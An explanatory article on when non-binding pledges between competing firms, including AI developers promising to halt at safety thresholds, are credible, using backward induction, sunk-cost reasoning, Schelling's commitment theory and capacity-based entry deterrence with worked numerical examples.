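# Non-binding commitments between competing firms after sunk investment: when they are credible and what makes them hold

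## What makes a promise to a competitor credible?

A non-binding commitment, or pledge, between competing firms is a public promise of restraint that carries no enforceable penalty. Two manufacturers might each announce that they will keep a new product off the market until safety trials end. Two developers of advanced AI systems might each promise to halt or add safeguards if their systems pass a safety threshold, which is a stated level of capability or risk. A firm that breaks a pledge may lose some goodwill, but it pays no fine and forfeits no deposit. With a binding commitment, a contract, law, deposit or technical device prevents a breach or penalizes it.

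Pledges matter most when a competitor acts on them. A firm that slows down because its rival has promised to slow down is taking a risk, since both firms may have spent large sums they cannot recover by the time the rival has to keep its promise. Whether the risk is wise depends on whether the rival will still want to keep its word then. The promise is credible if it will and others can see that it will. Even a sincere promise may not be credible, because the rival's incentives can change after the promise is made.

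Economists study this question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers that show how much each outcome is worth to each player. In a sequential game, the players move in turn, and later movers see at least some of the earlier moves. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that never arise. For example, "If you enter my market, I will slash my price" is part of a firm's strategy even if nobody enters. Much of the trouble with credibility lies in what players plan to do in situations that never arise.

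A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash set out in 1951, is a combination of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for using it. Players could not all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would then prefer to do something else. So if a firm would gain by breaking a pledge that everyone expects it to keep, nobody who understands the firm's position can go on expecting the firm to keep it.

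When players move in turn, however, Nash equilibrium by itself lets too much through.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates the problem using an incumbent and a potential entrant that meet only once, in a single market. The entrant first decides whether to enter. If it does, the incumbent can share the market or fight by cutting its price drastically. The market is worth 300 to a monopolist. If the firms share it, competition reduces total revenue to 100, which they split equally. In a price war, neither earns any revenue. Entry costs the entrant 10.

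| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 40 | 50 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −10 | 0 |

This game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. The entrant gets 40 rather than 0 from staying out, and the incumbent gets 50 rather than 0 from fighting, so neither has a reason to change.

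In the other, the incumbent plans to fight any entrant and the entrant stays out. This also satisfies Nash's definition. The entrant would lose 10 by entering against that plan, and as long as it stays out, the incumbent gets its best possible payoff of 300 and never has to fight. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would have to choose between 50 from sharing and 0 from fighting, and it would share. The entrant can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to stay out.

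Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because they solve the game from the last decision to the first. In the entry game, the incumbent decides last, and it shares because it prefers 50 to 0. Expecting this, the entrant enters and gets 40 instead of staying out and getting 0, which leaves only one of the two equilibria.

The German economist Reinhard Selten turned the idea into a formal definition in 1965. A subgame starts at a single decision, where the player who moves knows what has happened so far, and includes everything that can follow. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The equilibrium in which the incumbent deters the entrant by threatening to fight is not subgame-perfect, because fighting is the wrong choice in the subgame that starts after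 entry.

Selten originally called such equilibria "perfect". Ten years later, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he judged the word premature, renamed the 1965 concept "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter test based on the idea that players occasionally make mistakes. The stricter test leads to the same answer in the entry game. As Rasmusen points out, the incumbent would prefer a plan to share if there were even a small chance of entry.

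It would not help the incumbent to announce its threat. Rasmusen considers adding a message to the start of the game, in which the incumbent tells the entrant that it will fight, and concludes that the entrant would ignore it. After entry the incumbent still faces a choice between 50 and 0, whatever it said beforehand. Such a message is cheap talk: it costs nothing, binds nobody and leaves the payoffs as they were. (An incumbent that faces a whole series of entrants may have a reputation to protect, a complication that Selten raised in *The Chain Store Paradox*.)

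### The same test for promises

The entry game is about a threat, but the same reasoning applies whether the announced action would hurt or help the other player. Selten's refinement excludes what the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* calls "empty threats and promises."

In a game from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), each of two players can cooperate or not. Here, the players represent two firms and cooperation represents restraint. If both firms show restraint, each gets 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 2.

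Suppose firm A moves first and firm B chooses after seeing what A did. If A holds back, B gets 1 by holding back and 2 by going ahead, so it goes ahead. If A goes ahead, B gets −1 by holding back and 0 by going ahead, so it still goes ahead. A anticipates this and goes ahead too, because it would get −1 by holding back and 0 by going ahead. Both firms end up with 0, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 1 each.

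Suppose B says at the start, "I will hold back if you do." B wants A to believe this and may well believe it itself. But A can see that once it has held back, B will get 1 by keeping the promise and 2 by breaking it. The promise is therefore no more credible than the incumbent's threat. B loses from this too, because it misses out on a payoff of 1 that it could have had if it were able to commit itself.

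An empty promise is harder to sustain than an empty threat, however. A successful threat never has to be carried out, but a successful promise does, because the other side's cooperation makes it due. The incumbent's empty threat could therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, and ruling it out required subgame perfection. In Schelling's game, B's empty promise is not part of a Nash equilibrium, because B gains by cheating if A holds back.

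B lacks a way to make cheating unattractive to itself. Schelling observes that when the players of this game move in turn, the one who moves second must have the power to promise. If B can attach a penalty of more than 1 to its own cheating, its payoff from cheating falls below the 1 it gets by keeping its word. B then holds back if A does, A can rely on that, and each firm gets 1. With a penalty of one half, B would still get 1.5 by cheating, and A would be right not to trust the promise. Schelling makes the same point about commitments in general, saying that a player who takes on a penalty too small to change his choice merely imposes a loss on himself.

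Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same problem in the plans of a single policymaker. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was best at the outset but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government may prefer that a flood plain have no houses, but it will still build levees once houses are there. People who foresee this build houses there.

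### Threat, promise and commitment

Schelling developed most of the terms for these problems before Selten wrote his definition. Myerson links Selten's work directly to Schelling's. In 1964, Selten remarked that Schelling had raised important questions about how people can commit themselves to promises or threats, and that the cooperative approach to game theory had assumed such problems away.

In Schelling's usage, a commitment fixes a player's course of action in advance. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) illustrates this with a house that is worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying that this is his limit does him little good, because the seller knows he would pay $18,000 rather than lose the house. He then makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would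 now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds what the house is worth to him. His claim that he will not go above $16,000 is now true, and the seller must either accept that price or lose the sale.

A player makes a threat when he declares that he will respond to some move by the other side in a way he would rather not carry out. Schelling distinguishes this from a warning, in which the player only points out what he would have every incentive to do anyway. "We will fight" is a threat from a firm that would lose money in a price war, but a warning from one that would profit from lower prices, and the listener has good reason to take the warning seriously.

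Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever the agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Such commitments can be hard to make. In his example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath hold after the release. Schelling points out that corporations can make binding promises because they have the "right" to be sued. Without it, a company could not borrow money or sign a contract, since nobody would have grounds to rely on its word.

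*The Strategy of Conflict* notes that the party who receives a promise can enforce it or release the other side from it. If two competitors bind themselves with promises of restraint made only to each other, each is protected against the other, but outsiders who benefit from the restraint are not, because the firms can agree to release each other.

By these standards, "non-binding commitment" is close to a contradiction in terms, because a commitment in Schelling's sense removes an option or changes what an option is worth, and a pledge need do neither. He argued that a move, unlike mere talk, can alter the game by incurring costs or risks or by narrowing the remaining choices. But he allowed that a loud public declaration may bind a player whose reputation would suffer badly from going back on it, provided that others can observe the outcome.

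Schelling's best-known point is that giving up options can be an advantage: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the entry game, while the incumbent is free to share the market, the entrant comes in and the incumbent gets 50. If the incumbent could visibly rule out sharing before the entrant decides, the entrant would stay away to avoid a loss of 10, and the incumbent would keep its 300. Rasmusen recommends modelling this commitment as an additional move at the start of the game, so that anyone who claims that a firm can commit itself has to say when and how it does so.

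The means of commitment are often imperfect. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would free the buyer to pay more. A commitment is also useless if the other side never hears of it, because it gives up flexibility without influencing anyone. Schelling says a promise requires an authority that can punish a breach and a way to tell that a breach has occurred. A penalty clause therefore gives little assurance to a competitor that cannot observe what the other firm does in its laboratory.

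### Costs already paid and costs still ahead

A firm's incentive to keep its word depends on what it can still gain or lose when it decides, so the timing of its spending matters. When it compares its options, it should ignore sunk costs, which it cannot recover whatever it does, and count only avoidable costs, which depend on the option it picks.

Moving a cost from one category to the other can therefore reverse a decision, even if the amount stays the same. Rasmusen demonstrates this with a weak lawsuit that a plaintiff brings only in the hope of a settlement. Suppose, using illustrative numbers in place of his letters, that filing the suit costs the plaintiff 1, a trial costs each side 10, and the plaintiff's expected award at trial is 4. If the defendant refuses to settle, the plaintiff will drop the case rather than spend another 10 to win 4 on average. The defendant knows this and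 refuses to pay anything, so the plaintiff never files.

Now suppose the plaintiff pays its lawyer the 10 in advance, with no refund. If the defendant refuses to settle, the plaintiff can expect to gain 4 from a trial at no further cost, so it will go to court. Its threat to do so is now credible, even though its chances in court are no better than before. The defendant faces an expected award of 4 plus its own trial costs of 10, so it would pay up to 14 to settle. A plaintiff that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer collects 14 after spending 11.

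Paying early helps this plaintiff, which wants others to believe it will go ahead, but early spending makes a pledge to hold back less credible. Before a firm develops a product, it can save the development cost by stopping. Once it has spent the money, that reason to stop is gone, but it can still earn revenue from a release. Investment in production capacity is the standard industrial example of spending that changes later behaviour in this way. A rival deciding whether to rely on the pledge has to look at the costs and revenues that will remain when the firm decides whether to release, which may differ a good deal from those the firm faced when it made the promise.

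## What happens to a pledge when the game is solved backwards?

The example below uses backward induction to test a pledge in a two-firm game. The game and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### Two firms and four decisions

Firms A and B are each considering developing the same kind of product. Both have pledged to hold at a safety threshold, which means keeping any product that reaches the threshold off the market until better safeguards exist. The firms then make at most four decisions, and each firm sees every earlier decision.

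1. A decides whether to invest a sum K, which it cannot recover.
2. B decides whether to invest the same sum.
3. If both have invested, A chooses whether to hold, as it pledged, or to release its product.
4. B then makes the same choice.

A firm that does not invest gets 0. A firm that invests alone has the market to itself and gets 10, and the game ends there, because the pledge covers only the case in which both firms have a product to hold back. If both invest, their payoffs before subtracting K are these:

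| | B holds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 9 |
| **A releases** | A 9, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

If both firms hold, they later share a market for safer products. If only one releases, it takes most of the customers, and if both release, they cut into each other's profits. Each firm would rather have both hold than both release.

Game theorists call this an extensive game with perfect information. Osborne (2004) explains in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* that players in such a game can change their minds as events unfold, whereas a model in which each player picks a complete plan once and for all treats them as committed to it. A pledge without a penalty leaves both firms free to change their minds, so the extensive game is the right model for it.

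Models of real AI markets often have a similar order of moves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the provider of a language model invests in safety first, the firms that build on the model invest later, and then those firms compete for sales. The analysis starts with the competition and works back to the provider's investment.

### Why both firms release

B makes the last decision. If A has held, B gets 6 by holding and 9 by releasing. If A has released, B gets 2 by holding and 4 by releasing. B therefore releases in either case.

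A can work out before it chooses that B will release either way, so A will get 2 if it holds and 4 if it releases. A therefore releases, B does the same, and each gets 4 although both could have had 6. The reasoning would be the same if neither firm had made a pledge.

The two firms break their word for different reasons. B does it to gain, since it prefers 9 to 6, while A does it to protect itself, since it expects B to release and prefers 4 to 2. A would hold if it could rely on B to follow, because it would then get 6 rather than 4, but it has no reason to trust B. The first mover in Schelling's promise game is in the same position.

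K does not affect either decision, because it is a sunk cost by then. Suppose A has held. If K is 3, B nets 3 from holding and 6 from releasing. If K is 5, B nets 1 from holding and 4 from releasing. Releasing is better by 3 in both cases.

### How the size of the investment decides who enters

K matters before the firms spend it. Each firm knows it will earn 4 before costs if both invest, and compares that with K.

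Suppose K is 3. If A has invested, B nets 1 by investing and 0 by staying out, so it invests. If A has stayed out, B nets 7 by investing and taking the whole market, so it invests in that case too. A therefore expects B to invest whatever A does. Since A then nets 1 by investing and 0 by staying out, it also invests. Both firms release, and each nets 1.

If the pledge were binding, both firms would hold and each would net 3. Each would therefore pay up to 2 to have it made binding.

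Now suppose K is 5. If A has invested, B would lose 1 by investing, because it would earn 4 and pay 5. It stays out. A foresees this, invests, and nets 5 as the only firm in the market. The pledge never comes into play, since there is never a second product to hold back. (The game leaves open whether a lone investor would respect the threshold for reasons of its own.)

A binding pledge would also change this outcome, but A would not want it. B could then count on 6 with both firms holding, so it would invest and net 1. A would also net 1, down from 5. B could not pay A enough to agree, because B gains only 1 and A loses 4.

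The same calculation for other values of K gives the following pattern.

| Cost of investing | If the pledge is non-binding | If the pledge is binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K below 4 | Both invest and release; each nets 4 − K | Both invest and hold; each nets 6 − K |
| K between 4 and 6 | Only A invests and nets 10 − K | Both invest and hold; each nets 6 − K |
| K between 6 and 10 | Only A invests and nets 10 − K | Only A invests and nets 10 − K |
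| K above 10 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

The lecture notes *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* state that backward induction solves every finite game of perfect information, and that the solution is unique if there are no ties. Ties occur at the boundaries in the table. For example, if K is exactly 4 and the pledge is non-binding, B gets 0 whether or not it follows A into the market. Osborne uses an entry game with a similar tie to show that the first mover then cannot use backward induction to predict the response.

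### What a trusting firm would lose

When K is in the middle range, B loses money by believing the pledge. Suppose again that K is 5 and that B takes the pledge at face value when deciding whether to invest. B expects both firms to hold, which would leave it with a net gain of 1, so it invests. When the time comes to hold or release, A sees that B would gain by releasing if A held, so A releases. B's best response is to release as well. B spent 5 and earns 4, so it loses 1.

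A loses 1 too, instead of earning the 5 it would have made alone. At this level of K, A is better off if B thinks the pledge is worthless, even though a firm that makes a promise would normally want others to believe it. An established developer with costly facilities might therefore sign a pledge, resist every attempt to make it enforceable, and be content for the public to doubt it.

Trust can also hurt the first mover. If K is 3 and A holds because it expects B to hold too, B releases and nets 6, while A earns 2 on an investment of 3.

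### Restraint that attracts competitors

A objects to a binding pledge at K = 5 because restraint would make the market profitable enough to attract a second firm. Economists have studied this effect in cartels, where firms restrain price competition. Selten argued in 1984 that laws against cartels need not reduce firms' profits in the long run, and John Sutton later argued something similar. When firms agree to keep prices high, the extra profit attracts new firms until it is gone. When the agreement ends, prices fall, some firms leave or merge, and those that remain earn about as much as before.

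In the mid-1950s, price-fixing covered nearly half of British manufacturing industry, under agreements that were legal but no court would enforce. A 1956 law led most industries to abandon them. Symeonidis (2024), in *Unprofitable Cartels*, compared 38 industries in which the law ended collusion with 55 that it did not significantly affect. He found that the end of collusion reduced the number of firms by 15% or more between 1958 and 1973, but had no significant long-run effect on profitability.

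Most of these cartels had not kept newcomers out. Where they had, profits fell after the break-up but the number of firms did not. Across the formerly collusive industries, profitability also held up better where more firms disappeared. Symeonidis found no such link in the comparison group. This supports the entry explanation over the simpler possibility that the cartels had never worked.

The evidence applies to A's position only by analogy, since a cartel restrains prices and a safety pledge restrains releases. But it suggests that a firm's support for mutual restraint will depend on whether it expects restraint to attract rivals. The British agreements also worked for years without legal force. The two-firm game cannot explain this because its firms meet only once.

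### When a breach does not pay

Now suppose that a product released beyond the threshold has a one-in-five chance of causing an accident, which would cost a lone releaser 20 in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost is 4, so the payoff from releasing alone falls from 9 to 5. The other payoffs don't change.

B now prefers to hold after A has held, because 6 is more than 5. If A has released, B still releases, because 4 is more than 2. A therefore gets 6 by holding and 4 by releasing, so both firms hold, even without a pledge. Each firm can now expect 6 when it decides whether to invest, so both invest whether K is 3 or 5, as they would under a binding pledge.

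With one number changed, the firms would keep a pledge that was previously worthless, but they would not need to make it, because the payoffs already guarantee the same behaviour. If they did make it, an observer might wrongly credit the pledge for that behaviour.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds a similar reversal in a game about AI systems that design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Two players decide at the same time whether to start such a process. A player who starts one gains 1, and each process causes expected damage of r to both players. A player who starts alone therefore gets 1 − r, and the other gets −r. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, and if neither does, each gets 0.

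When r is 3/4, a player who starts alone gains 1/4, and a player who starts when the other does loses 1/2 instead of 3/4. Each therefore starts whatever the other does, and both lose 1/2 when they could have had 0 by both refraining. When r is 3/2, a player who starts alone loses 1/2, and refraining is better whatever the other does. The better choice changes at r = 1, where the damage to the player who starts equals the benefit. The other player suffers the same damage, but this doesn't affect the choice.

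Conitzer also considers the case where two processes are no more dangerous than one, for instance because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. With r still at 3/2, each player now does best by making the same choice as the other. He compares the players to two tenants of a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one is going to light them, the other may as well do the same, since the first tenant's candles would be enough to burn down a flammable house. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which neither starts a process.

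The two-firm game with a lone-release payoff of 5 has the same structure. Each firm's best response is to do what the other does, whether that is holding or releasing. The firms reach the better result because A can hold first and B can see that it has.

If B could not see A's choice, either result could be an equilibrium, even if A had acted months earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses two firms that plan marketing campaigns in secret to make the general point that what matters is what each firm knows about the other when it chooses, not which chooses first. When choices are hidden, a non-binding pledge might help the firms settle on holding. With the original payoff of 9, hiding A's choice would make no difference, since B releases either way.

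### The comparisons that decide credibility

The standard names for the four payoffs in the hold-or-release stage are the temptation (9), the reward for mutual restraint (6), the punishment for mutual breach (4), and the sucker's payoff (2). When the payoffs rank in that order from highest to lowest, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The comparison between temptation and reward matters most because it determines whether the last mover keeps its word to a firm that has kept its own. In the two-firm game, B's pledge is credible if releasing alone is worth less than 6 to B, but not if it is worth more.

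B's response to a breach by A depends on whether the punishment or the sucker's payoff is larger. Suppose the temptation is back at 9, but two releases would be so dangerous that each firm would get 1 from them instead of 4. If A released, B would hold, because it would get 2 by holding and only 1 by releasing. A would therefore release and get 9. This game is called chicken, and the firm that can break its pledge first has the advantage.

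Finally, the reward for mutual restraint has to exceed the punishment for mutual defection, or the firms have no reason to want restraint. This condition can fail even in games designed to represent a dangerous race. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 1 in a round when both are safe and 2 when both are unsafe, so without accidents they would do better to be unsafe together. Over the whole race, mutual safety becomes the better option only once an unsafe player's own accumulated risk exceeds about 13%, and even then being unsafe gives a higher payoff in each single round.

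It is much harder to tell which of these games real competitors are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That is a reasonable way to sort scenarios, but a real race could be any of the three, depending on how much a developer expects to suffer from its own accident. Conitzer reports that people at an AI safety meeting in October 2026 disagreed about whether the prisoner's dilemma described the choice they were discussing.

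### What the game assumes

The firms in this game meet only once, so A cannot respond after B releases. If they expected to compete repeatedly, B would have to weigh its gain of 3 against what A might do next. The game also has no penalty for breaking a pledge. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by contrast, the other player or an outside institution can punish a breach, and only players who have made a commitment face sanctions for unsafe conduct.

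The payoffs also have to include everything the firms care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to them and choose accordingly. Such a player can care about things other than money. If B's managers would regard a broken promise as a loss of more than 3, then B's true payoff from releasing alone is below 6, and it will hold. Someone who predicts a breach from revenue figures assumes that no such loss exists or that it is too small to matter.

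The model assumes that both firms know all the payoffs, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Suppose A doesn't know whether releasing alone is worth 9 to B, or only 5 because B fears an accident. If A releases, B will release in either case and A will get 4. If A holds, A will get 6 if B fears an accident and therefore holds too, and 2 if B releases. If q is the probability that B fears an accident, holding is worth 2 + 4q to A on average, so A should hold if q is above one half. B's public promise to hold will help persuade A only if a B that intended to release would have been less likely to make it.

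## How does money already spent change what a firm will do?

A sunk cost changes what a rational firm does next only through the asset that the money bought. In the two-firm game, the sum K had no effect on whether a firm held or released, but without the product that K had paid for, a firm would have had nothing to release. Most investments change later choices less abruptly, by making it cheaper to do more of something. A manufacturer that owns a factory can raise output by paying only for labour and materials, while a competitor without a factory has to build one first.

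### Capacity as a threat

In 1977 the economist Michael Spence argued that an established firm could use irreversible investment to keep competitors out. It would build more production capacity than it needed, charge a high price while it was alone in the market, and hold the spare capacity in reserve to expand if anyone entered. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* point out that Spence's equilibrium was not subgame-perfect, because the incumbent might not want to use all that capacity once a competitor had arrived.

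Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked how an incumbent's earlier decisions affect what an entrant expects after entry. In the model, the incumbent builds capacity, and the entrant sees it and decides whether to enter. If it enters, the two firms compete. Extra capacity can keep the entrant out only if the incumbent would find it profitable to use after entry.

The following example uses invented numbers but follows the structure of Dixit's model. Two firms make the same product, and its price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs 10 to produce and also requires a unit of capacity, which costs 30. The firms choose their outputs at the same time.

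A firm that has not yet built anything therefore pays 40 for each unit it makes. If it makes x units and its competitor makes y, it earns x(60 − x − y), which is highest when x is (60 − y)/2. If neither firm has built anything, each makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 20 × 20 = 400.

Now suppose the incumbent has already built capacity for 30 units and cannot resell it. Each of the first 30 units now costs it only 10 to make, while any unit beyond that still costs 40. The entrant pays 40 for every unit. If the incumbent makes 30, the entrant's best output is (60 − 30)/2 = 15. Against 15, the incumbent would make 37.5 units if they all cost 10, but only 22.5 if they all cost 40, so it makes exactly the 30 it has capacity for. The price is 55, and the entrant earns 15 × 15 = 225.

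If the entrant must spend another 250 to set up in the market, it will stay out, because it would lose 25 by entering. If the incumbent had built nothing, the entrant would have earned 400 before the setup cost and made a profit of 150.

Announcing an output of 30 would not have the same effect. Without the capacity, the incumbent would still have to pay 40 a unit after entry. Even if the entrant believed the announcement and made only 15 units, the incumbent would do best to make 22.5. The entrant can work out that both firms will make 20, so it enters.

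The incumbent paid 900 for its 30 units of capacity. If it had paid 1,500 for the same capacity, it would still make 30 units if the entrant came in, so the entrant would still stay out. If it had publicly burned 900 and built nothing, it would make only 20 units after entry, so the entrant would come in.

### How far the threat reaches

In this example the incumbent gives up nothing to keep the entrant out, because a monopolist that paid 40 a unit and feared no competition would build capacity for 30 anyway. In *Strategic Investment*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ellison calls this blockaded entry, a term from the economist Joe Bain. In deterred entry, the incumbent has to change its investment to keep the entrant out. In accommodated entry, it cannot keep the entrant out at a reasonable cost and prepares to compete.

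If setting up cost the entrant only 196, for example, the incumbent would need capacity for 32 units to leave the entrant no profit from entering. The incumbent's own profit as a monopolist would fall from 900 to 896, so it would give up only 4 to keep the market to itself.

Extra capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would use it after a competitor enters. Suppose setting up costs the entrant only 25. If the incumbent made 50 units, the entrant would earn 25 before that cost and have no reason to enter. But if the incumbent builds capacity for 50 and the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent's best output is 40 and the entrant's is 10, which earns the entrant 100 before the setup cost. The entrant knows the incumbent would leave 10 units of capacity idle, so the threat to make 50 does not keep it out. The incumbent would then earn 1,600 from production after spending 1,500 on capacity,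 a net gain of 100. It would have netted 450 by building capacity for 30 and accepting a competitor.

This result depends on how the firms compete. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) models firms that build capacity one after the other and then compete on price. Because new capacity takes time to build, an incumbent that deters entry in the model may hold idle capacity. Spence's conclusion can therefore be right in some markets even though his original argument for it fails.

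### The same capacity and a pledge of restraint

In Dixit's model, an incumbent's capacity makes its threat to produce a lot credible. The same kind of capacity makes a firm's pledge to limit output harder to believe.

Suppose the two firms each promise to make only 15 units. Together they would make 30, the monopoly output, and sell at a price of 70. The table shows what one firm earns in each case, depending on whether the firms have already built capacity for 30 units each. A firm that breaks its pledge makes whatever output earns it the most in that case.

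| What happens | Nothing built yet: profit after all costs | Capacity for 30 each: profit before the sunk 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm breaks the pledge alone | 506.25 | 1,350 |
| Both firms keep the pledge | 450 | 900 |
| Both firms break the pledge | 400 | 900 |
| The firm keeps the pledge alone | 337.50 | 675 |

Before the firms have built anything, a firm that breaks the pledge alone makes 22.5 units and gains 56.25. Once they have built their capacity, it makes 30 units and gains 450. It gains this much only because it has already paid for the capacity. The capacity for the extra 15 units costs 450, so if the firm still had to pay for it, raising output from 15 to 30 would gain it nothing.

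After the investment, the firms also no longer gain from mutual restraint. Before it, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each did better if both kept the pledge than if both broke it. Now each earns 900 whether both keep the pledge or both break it, so a firm could lose interest in the agreement even if it did not suspect the other of cheating.

Two firms that foresaw this would not both build capacity for 30, since each would spend 900 to earn 900. But the problem also arises without overbuilding. If each firm builds capacity for only 20, as it would without a pledge, each earns 1,000 if both use all of it and 900 if both keep the pledge. Before they invested, the pledge would have raised both firms' profits, but now it lowers them.

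With capacity for 30 units each, the firms could still gain from a looser agreement. If each made 22.5 units, each would earn 1,012.50 before subtracting sunk costs. Together they now prefer a higher output than before, because the cost of capacity no longer affects their choice. If the pledge was meant to protect people outside the two firms, those people have as much reason as ever to want the original limit, but the firms would now rather renegotiate it.

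A limit on construction would be easier to sustain than a limit on use. If each firm builds capacity for only 15 units, it has to buy more capacity before it can break the pledge, and the gain from breaking it is again 56.25. That gain is still positive, so the pledge is not credible in a single encounter, but a much smaller penalty would make it credible.

### How competitors respond

*Capital as a Commitment* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) extended the study of strategic investment from an entrant's single decision to enter or stay out to firms that build up capital over time and may try to limit each other's expansion. In 1984, Fudenberg and Tirole classified such investments, and Ellison uses their classification to explain why some firms invest more than they otherwise would and others less.

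An investment makes a firm "tough" if it reduces the competitor's profit and "soft" if it increases that profit. Capacity makes the incumbent in the worked example tough because it reduces the entrant's profit from 400 to 225. A firm trying to keep a competitor out always wants to look tough. If the competitor is going to enter anyway, whether it is better to look tough or soft depends on how the competitor will react.

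When firms compete on quantity, each usually does best to produce less if it expects the other to produce more. The entrant in the example cuts its output from 20 to 15 when it faces the incumbent's capacity, so investing heavily is profitable. Fudenberg and Tirole called this the "top dog" strategy. When firms compete on price, each usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so a firm does better to avoid investments that would make it aggressive. This is the "puppy dog" strategy.

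How a rival responds to restraint also depends on whether the firms compete on output or on price. In the worked example, if one firm cuts its output from 20 to 15, the other's best response is to raise its own from 20 to 22.5. If the firms competed on price, an increase by one would usually give the other a reason to raise its price too.

Some commitments make restraint more credible. Ellison describes a firm that promises to refund its early customers the difference if it later sells to anyone for less. Because a later price cut would then mean paying refunds on past sales, its competitor can expect the firm to keep its price up and can charge more itself. Both firms gain, and the competitor gains more because it owes no refunds. Unlike a pledge, this promise gives customers something they can claim. The example also shows that the firms' restraint may be bad for everyone else.

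### When a firm leaves its asset unused

A firm may leave an asset idle even when it would cost little to use. *Credible Spatial Preemption* (Judd, 1985) questioned the common argument that an established firm can keep competitors out by filling a market with its own products. Its example was a firm that sells both tea and coffee. Suppose the firm earns 100 from each, and then a competitor starts selling identical coffee. The two firms undercut each other until neither earns anything from coffee. Cheap coffee also attracts tea drinkers, which reduces the established firm's profit on tea to, say, 40.

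If the firm withdraws its coffee, the competitor can raise its price, some customers return to tea, and the profit on tea recovers to 70. Withdrawing is worth 30, so the firm will do it unless leaving the coffee market costs more. A competitor that expects this has good reason to enter. Judd found that monopoly is less likely to survive when the products are close substitutes, when exit is cheap and when competition between sellers of the same product is intense.

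Murooka (2013), in *A note on credible spatial preemption in an entry–exit game*, found an exception to Judd's result, which comes from a model with two locations. In Murooka's model, customers are spread around a circular city. An incumbent with stores in enough places can deter entry there, even though it is free to close them, if customers' travel costs rise in proportion to distance.

Judd's argument can help make a firm's pledge to hold back a product credible. A company whose new product would mostly take sales from its own older ones may be content to keep it off the market, even after paying to develop it. Its competitors may have no older products to protect, however, and would then have less reason to hold back.

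A firm's choices also depend on the costs it must pay to keep operating. *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, notes that many models assume an incumbent will never leave the market. If the incumbent can avoid some fixed costs by leaving, some ways of deterring entry stop working and others work better. Bagwell and Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, found that an entrant may then be able to build enough capacity to drive the incumbent out. To prevent this, the incumbent usually has to build less capacity at the start, and the higher its avoidable fixed costs, the less it can build.

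Avoidable costs can also make the pledge hold in the worked example. A firm with capacity for 30 units gains 450 by doubling its output from 15 if it alone breaks the pledge. If it had to spend 500 on staff and maintenance to open the unused half of its plant, it would lose 50 instead. Whether a firm will stay within a limit therefore depends partly on what it would still have to spend to exceed it.

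### Spare capacity as a means of retaliation

Spare capacity weakens a pledge by making it cheaper to break. But if the firms compete repeatedly, it also lets each one punish the other for breaking the pledge.

Suppose the firms now compete on price. They promise to charge 70 and sell 15 units each, which earns each of them 900 a year before capacity costs. If each has capacity for 30 units, a firm that charges slightly less than 70 can sell all 30 and earn almost 1,800. Its competitor can respond by selling everything it can make, but that only lowers the price to 40, where each firm still earns 900, so the firm that cheated is no worse off than if both had kept the promise.

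With capacity for 90 units each, a price war would push the price down to the operating cost of 10, and both firms would earn nothing. A firm would gain somewhat more from cheating, since it could charge 55, sell 45 units and earn 2,025. But it would gain the extra 1,125 only once, and would then lose 900 in each year of the price war that followed. If the war lasted two years, and the firm cared about those years nearly as much as the present one, cheating would not pay.

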